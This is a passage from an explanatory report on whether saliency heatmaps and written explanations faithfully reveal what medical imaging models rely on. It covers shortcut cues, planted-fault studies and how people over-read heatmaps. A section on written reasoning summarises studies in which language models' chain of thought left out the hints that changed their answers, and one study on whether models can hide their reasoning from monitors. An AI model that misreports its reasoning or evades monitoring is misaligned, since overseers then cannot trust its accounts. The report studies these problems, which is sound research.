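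This holds only if the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave differently near the image than further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

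The most serious doubt about the guarantee's practical weight is that it is a worst case over all models in the class, and real training may rarely produce the awkward ones. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this in part with results on average behaviour, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets, where these methods also failed to reveal how the model behaves. They found that complete and linear methods are often less reliable for such questions than the plain gradient, which describes very small changes correctly. In the table, the gradient would be 1, 0 and −1.

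The attributions are still correct shares of the difference from the baseline despite the theorem, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its map doesn't generally add up to the required total, and the proof doesn't apply to it. However, the fact that a method falls outside the proof is no evidence that its maps can be read as predictions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. To find out whether the pneumonia score depends on the hospital's label in the corner, one can swap the label on a few hundred films and check whether the scores change. This requires no heatmap, and it mostly avoids the problem of strange images because a film with another hospital's label is still fairly normal.

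### Agreement with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps from seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. It measured the overlap between map and outline, as a share of the area the two cover together, and whether the map's highest point fell inside the outline. A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident.

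The benchmark measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since it compares the map with where a radiologist sees disease. If the network had relied on the hospital's label, a perfectly faithful map would mark the label and score zero. A map that always marked the lower lungs would do fairly well on pneumonia, whatever the network had used. As with the misplaced effusion map, nobody can tell from a low score whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. The low scores are still evidence against using heatmaps to show doctors where the disease is.

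The same confusion arises with newer systems that accept both an image and a text. A user types a word, and a heatmap shows which parts of the image match it. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, describe maps that highlight a dog when the user has typed "cat", and they explain this geometrically. Such a model represents each text as a list of numbers, a vector, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. Write $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the vectors of "dog" and "cat", scaled to length 1, and $\theta$ for the angle between them. Then

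$$v_B = \cos\theta \; v_A + r$$

where $r$ is the part of "cat" that has nothing in common with "dog". If the map depends linearly on the text vector, the map for "cat" contains the map for "dog", multiplied by $\cos\theta$. For 1,000 common image classes, the average of $\cos\theta$ over all pairs was 0.59, and it was never zero.

When a heatmap for "cat" also highlights a dog, Bilgiç and colleagues call it a hallucination and propose removing the part that the two text vectors share before computing the map. But the model's matching score is linear in the text vector, so if the vector for "cat" contains some proportion of the vector for "dog", the score for "cat" contains the same proportion of the score for "dog". The dog therefore contributes to the score for "cat", and the odd-looking map may be the faithful one. The cleaned-up map may describe a query that the model never received.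 For a radiologist who typed "effusion" and saw the pneumonia highlighted, the cleaned-up map would be more convenient but possibly less informative about the system.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many current language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An X-ray system built on such a model could print a written explanation beside its score. Such text is easier to read than a heatmap, but its faithfulness is just as questionable, because nothing ensures that it includes everything that affected the answer.

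Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it computes by adding something to the prompt that shifts the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 tended to choose (A) for new questions too. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

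Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length, but the reasoning these models write still often omits what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A). When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length doesn't indicate a more complete account. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages don't carry over to them.

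The figures also depend on the task. A model can easily use a hint of this kind without writing anything down. But when a model can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), the text carries part of the computation. They found that models had great difficulty hiding their reasoning on such tasks without substantial help. Recognising pneumonia on a film is probably closer to the tasks that don't need written steps. A network like CheXNet does it with none, so a paragraph beside the score could leave out the hospital's label as easily as the models left out the professor.

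## What heatmaps catch and miss when assessors look for faults

A heatmap doesn't have to be very reliable to help with debugging, because a developer who sees it highlight an unexpected part of an image can alter that part and check whether the model's output changes.

The best-known success of this kind concerns a model that recognised horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The highest scores on the network's LRP maps lay over the horse and rider, while those on the Fisher vector classifier's maps lay over a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had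 such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

To test the suspicion, the team cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy couldn't expose the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this as a common problem with validation and test data. Researchers call models with this kind of fault "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

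Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with a procedure called SpRAy. The software computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common small size and groups them by similarity. A person then looks at a few maps from each group. For "horse", SpRAy found four groups:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
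- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag in wide pictures

The neural network, which had seemed sound, also had a fault. Its input had to be square, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The team had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this, and found it only through the clustering. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. The team were specialists looking for this sort of fault, so an assessor with a folder of heatmaps could easily miss one too.

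The horse tag formed two groups in the clustering because its position depended on the shape of the picture, so a tag that moved around freely might not form a recognisable group. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) similarly argues that audits based on attributions can hide cues that change location or appear only in some subsets of images.

### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

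The hospital's label in the running example has a real counterpart. The *Reproducibility study* reports that researchers found a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays, which correlated with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Several teams had reported accurate COVID-19 detectors trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector with CheXNet's architecture. Their negative images came from the public set used for CheXNet, and the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. The model lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

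The team made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. Some of the highlighting was on the lungs, but much of it was on the laterality markers (letters that identify the patient's left or right side), arrows, the corners of the X-rays and the diaphragm.

The researchers then swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker from the positive X-ray raised the log odds of COVID-19 on the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The marker from the negative X-ray lowered the log odds on the positive one by 5.63. When the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison, only four raised the negative X-ray's log odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's log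 odds by more. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the log odds, by 6.57.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their best argument is that testing at other hospitals, the obvious alternative, can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from any hospital, so a model that uses sex as a stand-in for COVID-19 may stay accurate wherever the disease is more common in the same sex. In this case, though, the loss of performance in Spain had already shown that there was a problem. The heatmaps suggested possible causes, and the swaps showed which of them affected the model's predictions.

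Some leads from heatmaps are never tested. Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues (2021), in *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps*, examined a classifier for camera images from a pedestrian underpass in Sweden. At night it labelled a pedestrian as a bicyclist with 93% confidence, and the heatmap was red along the kerb. The team found many training images with a distant bicyclist and a dark puddle along the kerb, so they suspected that the model had mistaken night-time shadows for water. An average heatmap of the whole test set also had high values in the top right corner and high up on a wall. The team found no reason for this in the training images but still took it as a sign of bias. It could equally have been an error of the attribution method, and they report no test in which they altered either area.

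### Faults that researchers planted

To measure how often heatmaps miss faults, researchers have to train models with known faults. Published cases of faults found with heatmaps can't provide this rate, because they leave out the faults that nobody found.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on photographs that showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the spurious cue. Overall, maps from 15 attribution methods did mark the background, but how well they scored depended on the reference map used for comparison. One reference spread all importance evenly over the background, and the other weighted the background by the scores it received when shown without an animal. All methods matched the weighted reference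 well, with structural similarity between 0.78 and 0.98. Against the even reference, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

The methods did much worse on another fault, mislabelled training images. When the team gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, maps of those images looked much like maps from a network trained with the right labels, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. This isn't surprising, because a wrong label doesn't change the dog in the picture, but it means heatmaps give little help in finding wrong labels, a common defect of medical training data.

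In the 2020 study, 54 people also acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They rated whether they would recommend it from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants rejected other kinds of faulty model more firmly, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Testers see fewer such errors from a model that relies on a spurious cue, because its predictions are right as long as the cue is present.

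### A suspected cue and an unknown one

Unlike the researchers in the bird and dog experiment, assessors may not know where to look for a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each task they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if none of the cues moved more than 10%.

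If the assessor suspects the tag, they test for it by making maps of images that contain it. The table compares those maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, again by structural similarity.

| Method | Bone age, faulty model | Bone age, sound model | Dog breeds, faulty model | Dog breeds, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
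| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty models' heatmaps match the tag fairly well, which counts in favour of heatmaps. But the sound models' heatmaps match it nearly as well, and for dog breeds the plain gradient matched the tag better on the sound model than on the faulty one. An assessor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a model uses it when it doesn't. The measure may exaggerate this problem, because two maps that are blank over most of the image count as similar there, even if they differ at the tag.

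*Feature salience* (2026) supports the same worry, using planted watermarks and differences in lightness. It concludes, in the words of its title, that "feature salience - not task-informativeness" drives explanations. A bright tag on a dark film is salient to any network, so a heatmap may highlight it whether or not it is informative for the task.

An assessor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and even a faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. For bone age, the similarity between the faulty and sound models' maps of untagged images was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The 2022 team treats values below 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ for those three methods. That difference would help an assessor who had a sound version of the model to compare against, but in practice there is only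 one model, and nothing in its maps shows that they should look different.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a score to compare them. The score can help researchers choose a method, but assessors still have difficulty recognising a faulty model without a sound one to compare it with.

What a heatmap shows also depends on the class it is computed for. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes skin-cancer models that associate sticking plasters with harmless lesions, because plasters appeared mostly beside those lesions in the training images. A plaster would lower the melanoma score, and Grad-CAM discards whatever lowers a score, so the map for "melanoma" would leave the plaster uncoloured even though it might cause the model to miss a cancer. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise making the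 map for the class that the suspected cue favours, but this again requires assessors to suspect the cue first.

In the 2022 study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told only one group about possible spurious cues. The uninformed group gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, while sound models got 4 either way. The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty model. The informed group also gave it a median of 3 with SmoothGrad. Only informed participants who used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen, rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

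*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a similar design to test a method that traces an error back to pixels in the training images. The researchers put a coloured patch on some training pictures of dogs, then put the same patch on test pictures of ships and checked whether the maps marked the patch. The patched ships produce the error that the method traces, but somebody who didn't know about the patch would have no reason to make them.

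### Cues that have no place in the image

Some spurious cues have no particular location in an image. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the brightness, contrast and grain of the entire film. A heatmap only assigns scores to locations, so it can't show such a cue well.

Suppose a faulty pneumonia classifier responds only to the average brightness of the film:

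$$F(x) = \frac{w}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n x_i$$

The gradient is $w/n$ for every pixel, so the gradient map has the same colour everywhere, which would at least look strange. Integrated gradients with a black baseline correctly gives each pixel's share of the score as $w x_i / n$, so its map reproduces the film in different colours. The palest areas, including any pneumonia, get the strongest colour. The radiologist would see red over the diseased lung and probably approve, although the model can't tell an opacity from an underexposed film.

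A model that responds to sharpness would be about as hard to catch. Sharpness depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, which are largest at edges, so a gradient map would tend to trace the ribs and the outline of the heart. A reader might take this as a sign that the model had learned some anatomy.

The attribution methods mostly failed to mark the blur in the 2022 experiment, even though it affected only the background and so had a location to mark. Similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticizes most analyses of attribution maps for examining one image at a time and assuming that a person can see the cue. It proposes computing correlations over many maps instead, which can locate regions linked to a named attribute such as a patient characteristic.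 This makes the search less dependent on individual examples, but the result is still a set of regions.

Assessors can look for such cues without heatmaps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that try to separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays using only one property. If a model given only sharpness does better than chance, the dataset contains a sharpness shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but none in three others that medical professionals had curated. This method shows what a classifier could have learned from the data. An assessor can test whether the classifier did learn it by sharpening or brightening some X-rays and running the classifier again. *RoentMod* (2025) extends this idea to synthetic changes in chest X-rays, partly because experts would otherwise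 have to review large sets of heatmaps by hand.

### Why a clean set of maps is weak evidence

Heatmaps are better at raising a suspicion than at removing one. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20% of the pneumonia classifiers submitted for certification have a hidden fault. An assessor looks at a set of heatmaps for each and judges whether they look normal. They look normal for 90% of the sound models and 60% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 models:

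| | Maps look normal | Maps look suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Share that is faulty | 14% | 50% | 20% |

A suspicious set of heatmaps raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 50%. That justifies a direct test, such as swapping the markers, which can confirm or rule out the fault. A normal-looking set lowers the chance only to about 14% and gives the assessor nothing further to test. The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed likewise expected explanations to help more with finding errors than with giving assurances.

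How much a clean set of heatmaps lowers the chance of a fault depends mostly on how often faulty models produce normal-looking maps. If the model relies on a cue that the assessor suspects and can see, only 10% of faulty models might produce such maps, and a clean set would lower the chance of that fault from 20% to under 3%. If the cue is a blur or a scanner type, faulty models might produce normal-looking maps as often as sound ones, and the chance would stay at 20%.

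Looking at more maps helps only with some faults. If the tag is on one film in five, a random sample of ten films has an 11% chance of containing no tag, and a sample of twenty has a 1% chance. If it's on one film in a hundred, even a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no tag. A larger sample solves that problem but doesn't help with a brightness cue, which is present on every film and leaves no recognisable mark on any of them. If all 120 undetected faults in the table are of that kind, the chance of a fault remains 14% however many maps the assessor looks at.

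A direct test covers fewer faults but can rule them out more firmly. Suppose each faulty model has one fault, and half of them rely on the hospital's label. If swapping labels reliably detects that fault, 100 of the 900 models that pass are still faulty, or 11%. That is lower than the 14% for models that pass the heatmap check, even though the swap tests for only one cue.

All of this assumes that the assessor chose the films. If the manufacturer picks the maps after seeing them, it can find a clean set for almost any model. The horse classifier would pass easily, since four fifths of its horse pictures had no tag. If sound and faulty models both yield clean selections every time, a clean selection leaves the chance of a fault at 20%. A suspicious map in such a selection would be even more worrying, because the manufacturer presumably had better ones to choose from. A clean set counts even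 as much as it does in the table only if the assessor draws the films at random from the whole range of intended use and fixes the attribution method and colour scale beforehand.

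## How people infer the AI's reasoning from a heatmap

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only positions and colours. When a radiologist sees a red patch over the lower left lung beside a score of 0.91, anything else they conclude about the network comes from their own assumptions.

### What a heatmap leaves open

The table lists questions that the red patch doesn't settle. For each one, it gives the answer a reader will probably assume and another that could produce the same picture.

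| Open question | Likely assumption | What might be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which property of the patch counted? | The opacity the radiologist sees there | Its brightness, or an electrode lying over it |
| In which direction did it count? | It raised the pneumonia score | It lowered the score, and the software dropped the signs |
| How much did it count? | A lot, because the red is strong | Very little, and the software stretched the colours |
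| Compared with what? | A healthy lung | A black image, or whatever baseline the developer chose |
| What if the patch were clear? | The score would fall | The score would stay, because of disease in another lobe |
| Does the same hold for the next patient? | Yes, the network looks for opacities | On the next film it relies on the hospital's label |
| Is the answer right? | Yes, the network found the disease | The network marked the right place and gave the wrong diagnosis |

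The assumptions in the middle column may well be true, but the heatmap can't confirm them because it could look the same if they were false. A reader who thinks it confirms them is over-reading, which means drawing a conclusion about the model that the explanation doesn't contain.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found evidence of such errors. Participants misinterpreted how relevant features were to the AI. They also tended to infer from a heatmap that the AI was correct, even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain. Results varied widely between and within studies, so the review doesn't show that every reader makes these mistakes. A theory of how people infer what a heatmap leaves out would help to predict when they make them.

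### Comparing the map with one's own explanation

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed that people understand an AI much as they understand another person. Without other information, they expect it to decide as they would. When they see a heatmap, they imagine which parts of the image they would mark to justify each possible answer. The more the heatmap resembles their own marking for an answer, the more they believe the AI gave that answer.

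The theory expresses this as Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the image, $e$ the heatmap and $c$ a possible answer. The reader's belief after seeing the heatmap is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\, P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\, P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the prior, the reader's guess about the AI's answer before seeing the heatmap. The likelihood $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the probability that the reader would have given this heatmap as a reason for answer $c$. If $s_c$ is the similarity between the heatmap and the reader's own marking for $c$, then

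$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - s_c)\big]$$

The likelihood falls off exponentially as the two maps become less alike, a pattern the psychologist Roger Shepard found in how people generalise from one stimulus to another. The number $\lambda$ sets how fast it falls and is the only quantity fitted to the data. Similarity is measured by the cosine, which is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern of values and 0 if they don't overlap.

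With two possible answers, A and B, the formulas reduce to

$$\frac{P(A \mid e, x)}{P(B \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} \, \exp\big[\lambda\,(s_A - s_B)\big]$$

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI will report pneumonia on a film and a 30% chance that it will report effusion. The radiologist would mark the pale area in the lower lobe to justify pneumonia, and the fluid at the base of the lung to justify effusion. Let $\lambda$ be 3 (all these numbers are invented). If the heatmap has a similarity of 0.9 to the first marking and 0.3 to the second, the radiologist's odds for pneumonia rise by a factor of about 6, which raises the probability from 70% to 93%. If the similarities are swapped, the probability falls to 28%.

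If the heatmap marks only the hospital's label, its similarity to both markings is 0 and the belief stays at 70%. A real radiologist would probably become suspicious, but the theory covers only beliefs about which answer the AI gave. Because the cosine ignores a map's overall strength, the theory also predicts that a faint map changes the belief as much as a strong one with the same pattern, even if the software uses one colour scale for all patients.

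If the theory is right, what people infer about the AI's reasoning depends mostly on how plausible the heatmap looks. The map from the brightness-only classifier in the previous section would resemble the radiologist's own marking and so strengthen the belief that the AI had detected pneumonia.

### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 everyday photographs, of which a neural network had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given. One was the true label, and the other was the AI's wrong answer or, if the AI had been right, a class it often confused with the true one. After exclusions, 41 participants had seen only the photographs and 46 had also seen heatmaps.

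Other participants supplied the markings required by the theory. A group of 65 people outlined the object named by the true label, and a group of 72 outlined the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to if it gave the other label. The researchers averaged these outlines and compared them with the heatmaps. They took the prior from the answers of the people who saw no heatmap.

People who saw no heatmap expected the AI to be right on 73% of the photographs, though it was right on only 34%. The researchers take this as evidence that people project their own judgement onto the AI. But these photographs are easy for people, so someone who assumed that AI is accurate would have answered the same way. Separating the two explanations would require pictures that people often get wrong.

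For people who saw heatmaps, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the average answers for each photograph. The team hadn't planned this calculation in advance. The correlation also overstates what the theory explains about heatmaps, because the predictions start from the answers other people gave to the same photographs without seeing heatmaps.

The planned comparisons with reduced versions of the theory are more informative. Yang and colleagues fitted each version to 88 photographs, predicted the answers for the remaining one and repeated this for every photograph. Removing the heatmap from the theory and keeping only the prior raised the mean squared error by 0.014. Comparing maps pixel by pixel instead of using the cosine raised it by 0.005. A third version, in which belief didn't always increase with similarity, raised it by 0.015. All three differences were statistically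 significant, so the heatmap changed people's beliefs, and its resemblance to their own markings helped to predict how.

It is less certain that people reason about the AI as they would about a person. For the true label, participants had only outlined the object, so a reader who followed the rule "if the colours are on the toaster, the AI labelled it a toaster" would behave much as the theory predicts without imagining any reasons. This difference hardly matters for a certificate, since either way people judge the AI by whether the colours fall where they would look themselves. Heatmaps made people's predictions less accurate on 33 of the 89 photographs.

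The theory also describes averages across lay participants, and radiologists may mark a film differently. Yang and colleagues note that guessing the AI's answer is a few steps removed from auditing it.

### Explanations that are easy to understand and easy to over-read

People also use an explanation to draw conclusions that go beyond the AI's answer. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index.

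The models were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions. Both are transparent, so the explanations were exactly faithful and any error was the reader's own. None of the explanations was a heatmap over an image. Each participant saw four kinds:

- a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance to the model
- a decision surface, which is a two-dimensional plot of how the prediction changes with two measurements while the rest stay fixed
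- a counterfactual, a sentence naming changes that would have led to a different prediction
- the model's own structure, as an equation or a tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For the bar chart, one statement was that the model used all seven measurements and that glucose was the most important, and the other was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The right answer to the second was "cannot infer", because the chart shows how much a measurement matters but not in which direction. An unsigned heatmap has the same limit, so a reader is wrong to assume that the red areas raised the pneumonia score.

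The table shows how often participants were right. In the last column, only the 39% is a reported figure. The other three are estimates worked out from the study's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Right about stated information | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
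| Model's structure | 50% | about 27% |

When the information was missing, participants were right less than a third of the time for most of the explanations, which is worse than choosing among the three answers at random. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance chart were more confident than those who realised they couldn't. Participants who understood the stated information better were not significantly better at noticing what was missing.

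Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that people can understand an explanation well and still not notice its limits. The two explanations people found easiest, the importance chart and the decision surface, misled more people than the counterfactual did. The researchers go further and conclude that the easiest explanations are also the most misleading, but these two weren't significantly worse than the model's structure, which people found hard to understand.

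The question format may partly explain the result. Participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was the right answer four times. People who take a survey may expect its questions to have answers. A radiologist may feel a similar pressure, since a patient is waiting and the heatmap seems to show a reason for the AI's output.

### The feeling of having understood

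A heatmap may also make people feel that they understand more than they do. Psychologists call a general form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rate their understanding of everyday devices lower after having to explain how they work.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations. They asked participants to imagine lending money through a website where an AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. The screen showed a table of 16 loan requests as a heatmap, with cells shaded by their SHAP values, red for details that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it.

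Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online. They explored the shaded table, wrote down how they thought the AI worked, took a test on predicting its output and then saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also understood how features interact. The online group gave a first rating after seeing the predictions without any shading.

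| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the moderated group, ratings fell as soon as people had to put their understanding into words. The online participants spent less time on each task, and their ratings hardly changed until they saw their results. Their final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanation.

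The study doesn't show that the shading caused most of the illusion. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 without it, and the shading added only 0.42. The study also had no comparison group that took the test without explanations, and people might lower their rating after any disappointing result.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how people turn single cases into general rules. Some assumed that a feature always pushed the risk in the same direction. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but such rules often missed another relevant feature. Some participants called the AI illogical when a case broke their rule. An assessor who decides from ten heatmaps that the network "looks at the lungs" is generalising in the same way, and may be just as unaware of the limits.

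Researchers who evaluate heatmaps often still ask people how well they feel they understand the network. For example, Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate whether gradient maps from three versions of a network gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether the maps made them trust the classification. Such ratings may show which maps people prefer, but given the results of Chromik and colleagues, they are poor evidence that people have understood the network. A manufacturer shouldn't offer them to an assessor as good evidence of understanding.

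### How the display affects what people see

These errors all concern conclusions that go beyond the colours, but people also misread the colours themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues found this with highlighted words. They showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded to indicate its importance to an AI that judged whether a review was positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word had been to the AI. The shade gave the answer directly, and the researchers had assigned the shades at random, so nothing else about the word should have affected the ratings.

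Shade had by far the largest effect, but several irrelevant properties also affected the ratings. For words with the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and higher for strongly positive or negative words. The researchers suggest that participants partly answered the easier question of which words they would have found important themselves. One person rated a full stop only 3 out of 7 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because it seemed unimportant.

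That remark fits the idea that people use their own reasoning to interpret an explanation. It also suggests how someone might overlook a real warning. A radiologist who sees red over the hospital's label could dismiss it because labels don't matter in diagnosis.

The team repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of positive or negative wording appeared only in the first study, so it is less certain. Participants also compared shades within a sentence instead of judging each on a fixed scale. On a chest X-ray, the same colour might therefore look more or less important depending on the colours around it.

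In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested how drawing style changes people's judgement of image explanations. Ninety participants each looked at Grad-CAM maps of 60 photographs. One third saw heatmaps, one third contour lines, and one third masks that only divided the image into important and unimportant areas. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different thresholds or colour ranges and selected every version that captured the object well.

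The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when a map covered the object but spread well beyond it, and 2.41 when it covered only part of the object. For maps that spread too far, they accepted 3.90 versions when the map was drawn as a heatmap, 4.24 when it was drawn as contours, and only 2.63 when it was drawn as a mask. Participants seem to have taken the weaker colours as a reason to ignore areas outside the object, which a mask doesn't allow.

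Grad-CAM's coarse grid tends to produce broad patches, so this tolerance could help a manufacturer. A patch that covers half the lung may satisfy a reader because the pneumonia lies somewhere inside it. The experiment measured only whether a map seemed to fit an object, and participants who saw one version at a time might have judged differently. Still, two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same attribution scores because their software displays them differently.

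### Whether captions or training reduce over-reading

A manufacturer might respond to these findings by adding a caption, such as "Red marks areas that affected the score. It does not show why they mattered or whether the score is correct." None of the experiments above compared readers with and without such a caption, so they give only indirect evidence about whether it would work.

Xuan and colleagues put a short description beside each explanation, telling participants, for example, that the importance chart showed how important each measurement was overall. The answer options also included "cannot infer" as a reminder that information could be missing. Most participants still read more into the chart than it showed. But the description stated only what the chart showed, and a direct warning about what it didn't show might have worked better.

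Xuan and colleagues doubt that a caption warning people about what an explanation omits would be enough. An explanation omits too much for any caption to list, and people may not know how to apply the warnings. The researchers suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as an importance chart and a counterfactual, but they didn't test this.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of highlighted text in which people did better without explanations, advises designers not to call such maps explanations. It recommends presenting them as a way to explore the data and encouraging users to check the AI's predictions thoroughly in any case. The advice is sensible because the word "explanation" prompts people to look for a reason, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether a different word changes what they infer.

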